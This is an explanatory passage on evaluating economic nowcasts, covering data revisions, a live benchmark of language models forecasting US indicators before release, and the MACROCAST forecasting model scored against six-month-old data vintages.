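The autoregression is more accurate than the revision-aware model on first releases and less accurate on mature figures. This looks like the reversal in the Indian GDP study, but 48 forecasts are too few to establish it. The revision-aware model's lead on mature figures is 0.031, with a 95% interval from −0.148 to 0.195. If errors kept the same spread, it would take about 1,500 forecasts for a lead that small to reach twice its standard error, or more than 60 years of data for two monthly series. The autoregression scored better on mature figures when Ahmed evaluated the whole predicted distribution instead of a single number.

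The apparent reversal disappeared when Ahmed repeated the experiment with five sets of random numbers and one more published version. The revision-aware model then had larger average errors than the autoregression on both first releases (1.411 against 1.170) and mature figures (1.231 against 1.007). The revision-aware model has many more coefficients to estimate and few examples to learn from.

Another pair of models did change places. The state-space model, which separates the hidden level from a fading release error, was slightly less accurate than the autoregression on first releases (1.190 against 1.170) but more accurate on mature figures (0.918 against 1.007). This makes sense, because removing the release error helps to predict mature figures, which no longer contain it, while the autoregression carries last month's error forward and so can partly predict the error in the next first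 release. The artificial data suit the state-space model, however, because their errors fade in the way it assumes.

In the last row of the table, Ahmed deliberately gave the autoregression later revisions of past months. This lowered its error on mature figures and raised it on first releases, but only the increase was clearly larger than chance. A researcher who uses revised inputs by mistake can therefore get worse results when scoring against first releases, so poor accuracy does not prove that a test was free of hindsight.

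### Language models tested before the release

Testing large language models on old releases may measure memory, because their training text includes past economic figures. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by collecting nowcasts before each figure came out. It tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, all with web search, on sixteen US indicators, including GDP, payrolls, CPI and PCE inflation, retail sales and home sales. Each model produced a new nowcast every hour until the official release, for releases from 1 December 2025 to 5 May 2026. All four models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

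The benchmark is the agency's first published figure, which for GDP is BEA's first estimate. The prompt gave the month of publication, so this figure was also the models' target.

The size of a nowcast's error depends on which release it is compared with. For the first quarter of 2026, GPT-5's last nowcasts of GDP growth were between 2.1% and 2.3%. They were 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points above BEA's first estimate and 0.5 to 0.7 points above its second. They almost exactly matched the third estimate, but were 0.2 to 0.4 points below the figure in September's annual update.

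The headline result does not compare nowcasts with releases directly. For each release, Zhao and colleagues take the gap between the nowcast and the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of economists, which they call the consensus. From past data they know how share prices usually react when an indicator differs from the consensus, so they convert the gap into a predicted price change. They compare this with the actual change in S&P 500 futures from 5 minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it. The score is

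(C − M) / (C + M),

where M is the sum of the model's squared errors in predicting these price changes, and C is the same sum for the consensus, which implies no change. A score of zero ties with the consensus, and a positive score beats it.

GPT-5 scored +0.004, effectively tying the consensus. The other three models scored somewhat below zero, and the weakest, Qwen3-80B, did no better than a simple time-series model. Results varied widely by indicator. The models generally beat the consensus on production and housing, tied it on the labor market and did worse on spending and inflation. CPI inflation, retail sales and the PCE price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

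A model could also score almost exactly zero by copying the consensus, so Zhao and colleagues checked for this. GPT-5's final nowcasts typically differed from the consensus by 0.42 times the usual size of a surprise, and its nowcasts did not move towards the consensus as the release approached. GPT-5 therefore seems to have tied with the economists without copying their numbers.

This scoring method adds noise because share prices react to the released figure but also move for other reasons, and even a perfect nowcast would miss those other movements. If surprises in the data explained 20% of the squared price changes, a perfect nowcast would have M = 0.8C and score only 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. Since nobody could have foreseen the other movements, they act like the proxy error in a squared return and mainly make differences between models harder to detect in a test with fewer than 80 releases.

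Zhao and colleagues use share prices to give important indicators more weight. They could have kept these weights and compared the nowcasts with the published figures, which would have removed most of the noise.

A second score measures the profit from betting on the nowcasts on Polymarket, an online prediction market. On GDP, three of the four language models earned more than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, though less than the New York Fed's. On unemployment, the best language model beat the Chicago Fed. On CPI inflation, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus beat all four. The evidence is weaker than the number of bets suggests. For example, a single BEA release settled all 1,423 of GPT-5's hourly bets on first-quarter GDP.

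In a later test, from July to August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with a team of agents based on the same model. The team scored +0.020 and the single model −0.080. The single model predicted surprises 1.5 times as large as the real ones on average, and it got the direction right only 38% of the time. The team was right 54% of the time and predicted much smaller surprises. Predicting smaller surprises is enough by itself to move this score towards zero, because a nowcast equal to the consensus always ties with it.

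### A benchmark six months old

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, scored forecasts against the data vintage released about six months after each target month. They chose this vintage to avoid the noise in the first figures and the effect of much later revisions.

MACROCAST, a small forecasting model, avoids the memory problem differently from the live test. Its makers first trained it on about ten million artificial series. For each forecast date, they then trained it further on series simulated from standard economic models fitted only to data published by that date. Its training therefore included no later or revised figures, so they could test it on archived vintages back to 1999.

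The test covers 123 monthly US series up to December 2024 and excludes forecasts for the first half of 2020. The table shows each model's RMSE divided by an autoregression's RMSE, for the median series.

| Model | Current month | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.996 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.029 |

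MACROCAST's largest gain among the headline indicators was for payroll employment, where its one-month-ahead RMSE was 25% below the autoregression's. On the median series, its differences from Chronos-2 are below 0.01, small enough that a different benchmark could plausibly reverse them.

The comparison may also favour Chronos-2. Its training data could include the months it had to forecast, probably as revised figures, because most databases hold only the latest values. A six-month-old benchmark would favour a model trained on those figures more than a first release would, as it favoured the autoregression with hindsight in Ahmed's artificial data.

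As with GDP, figures of the same age can be at different stages of revision. Carriero and colleagues score against an October payroll figure in April, after February's benchmark revision, but against a March figure in September, before the next one.
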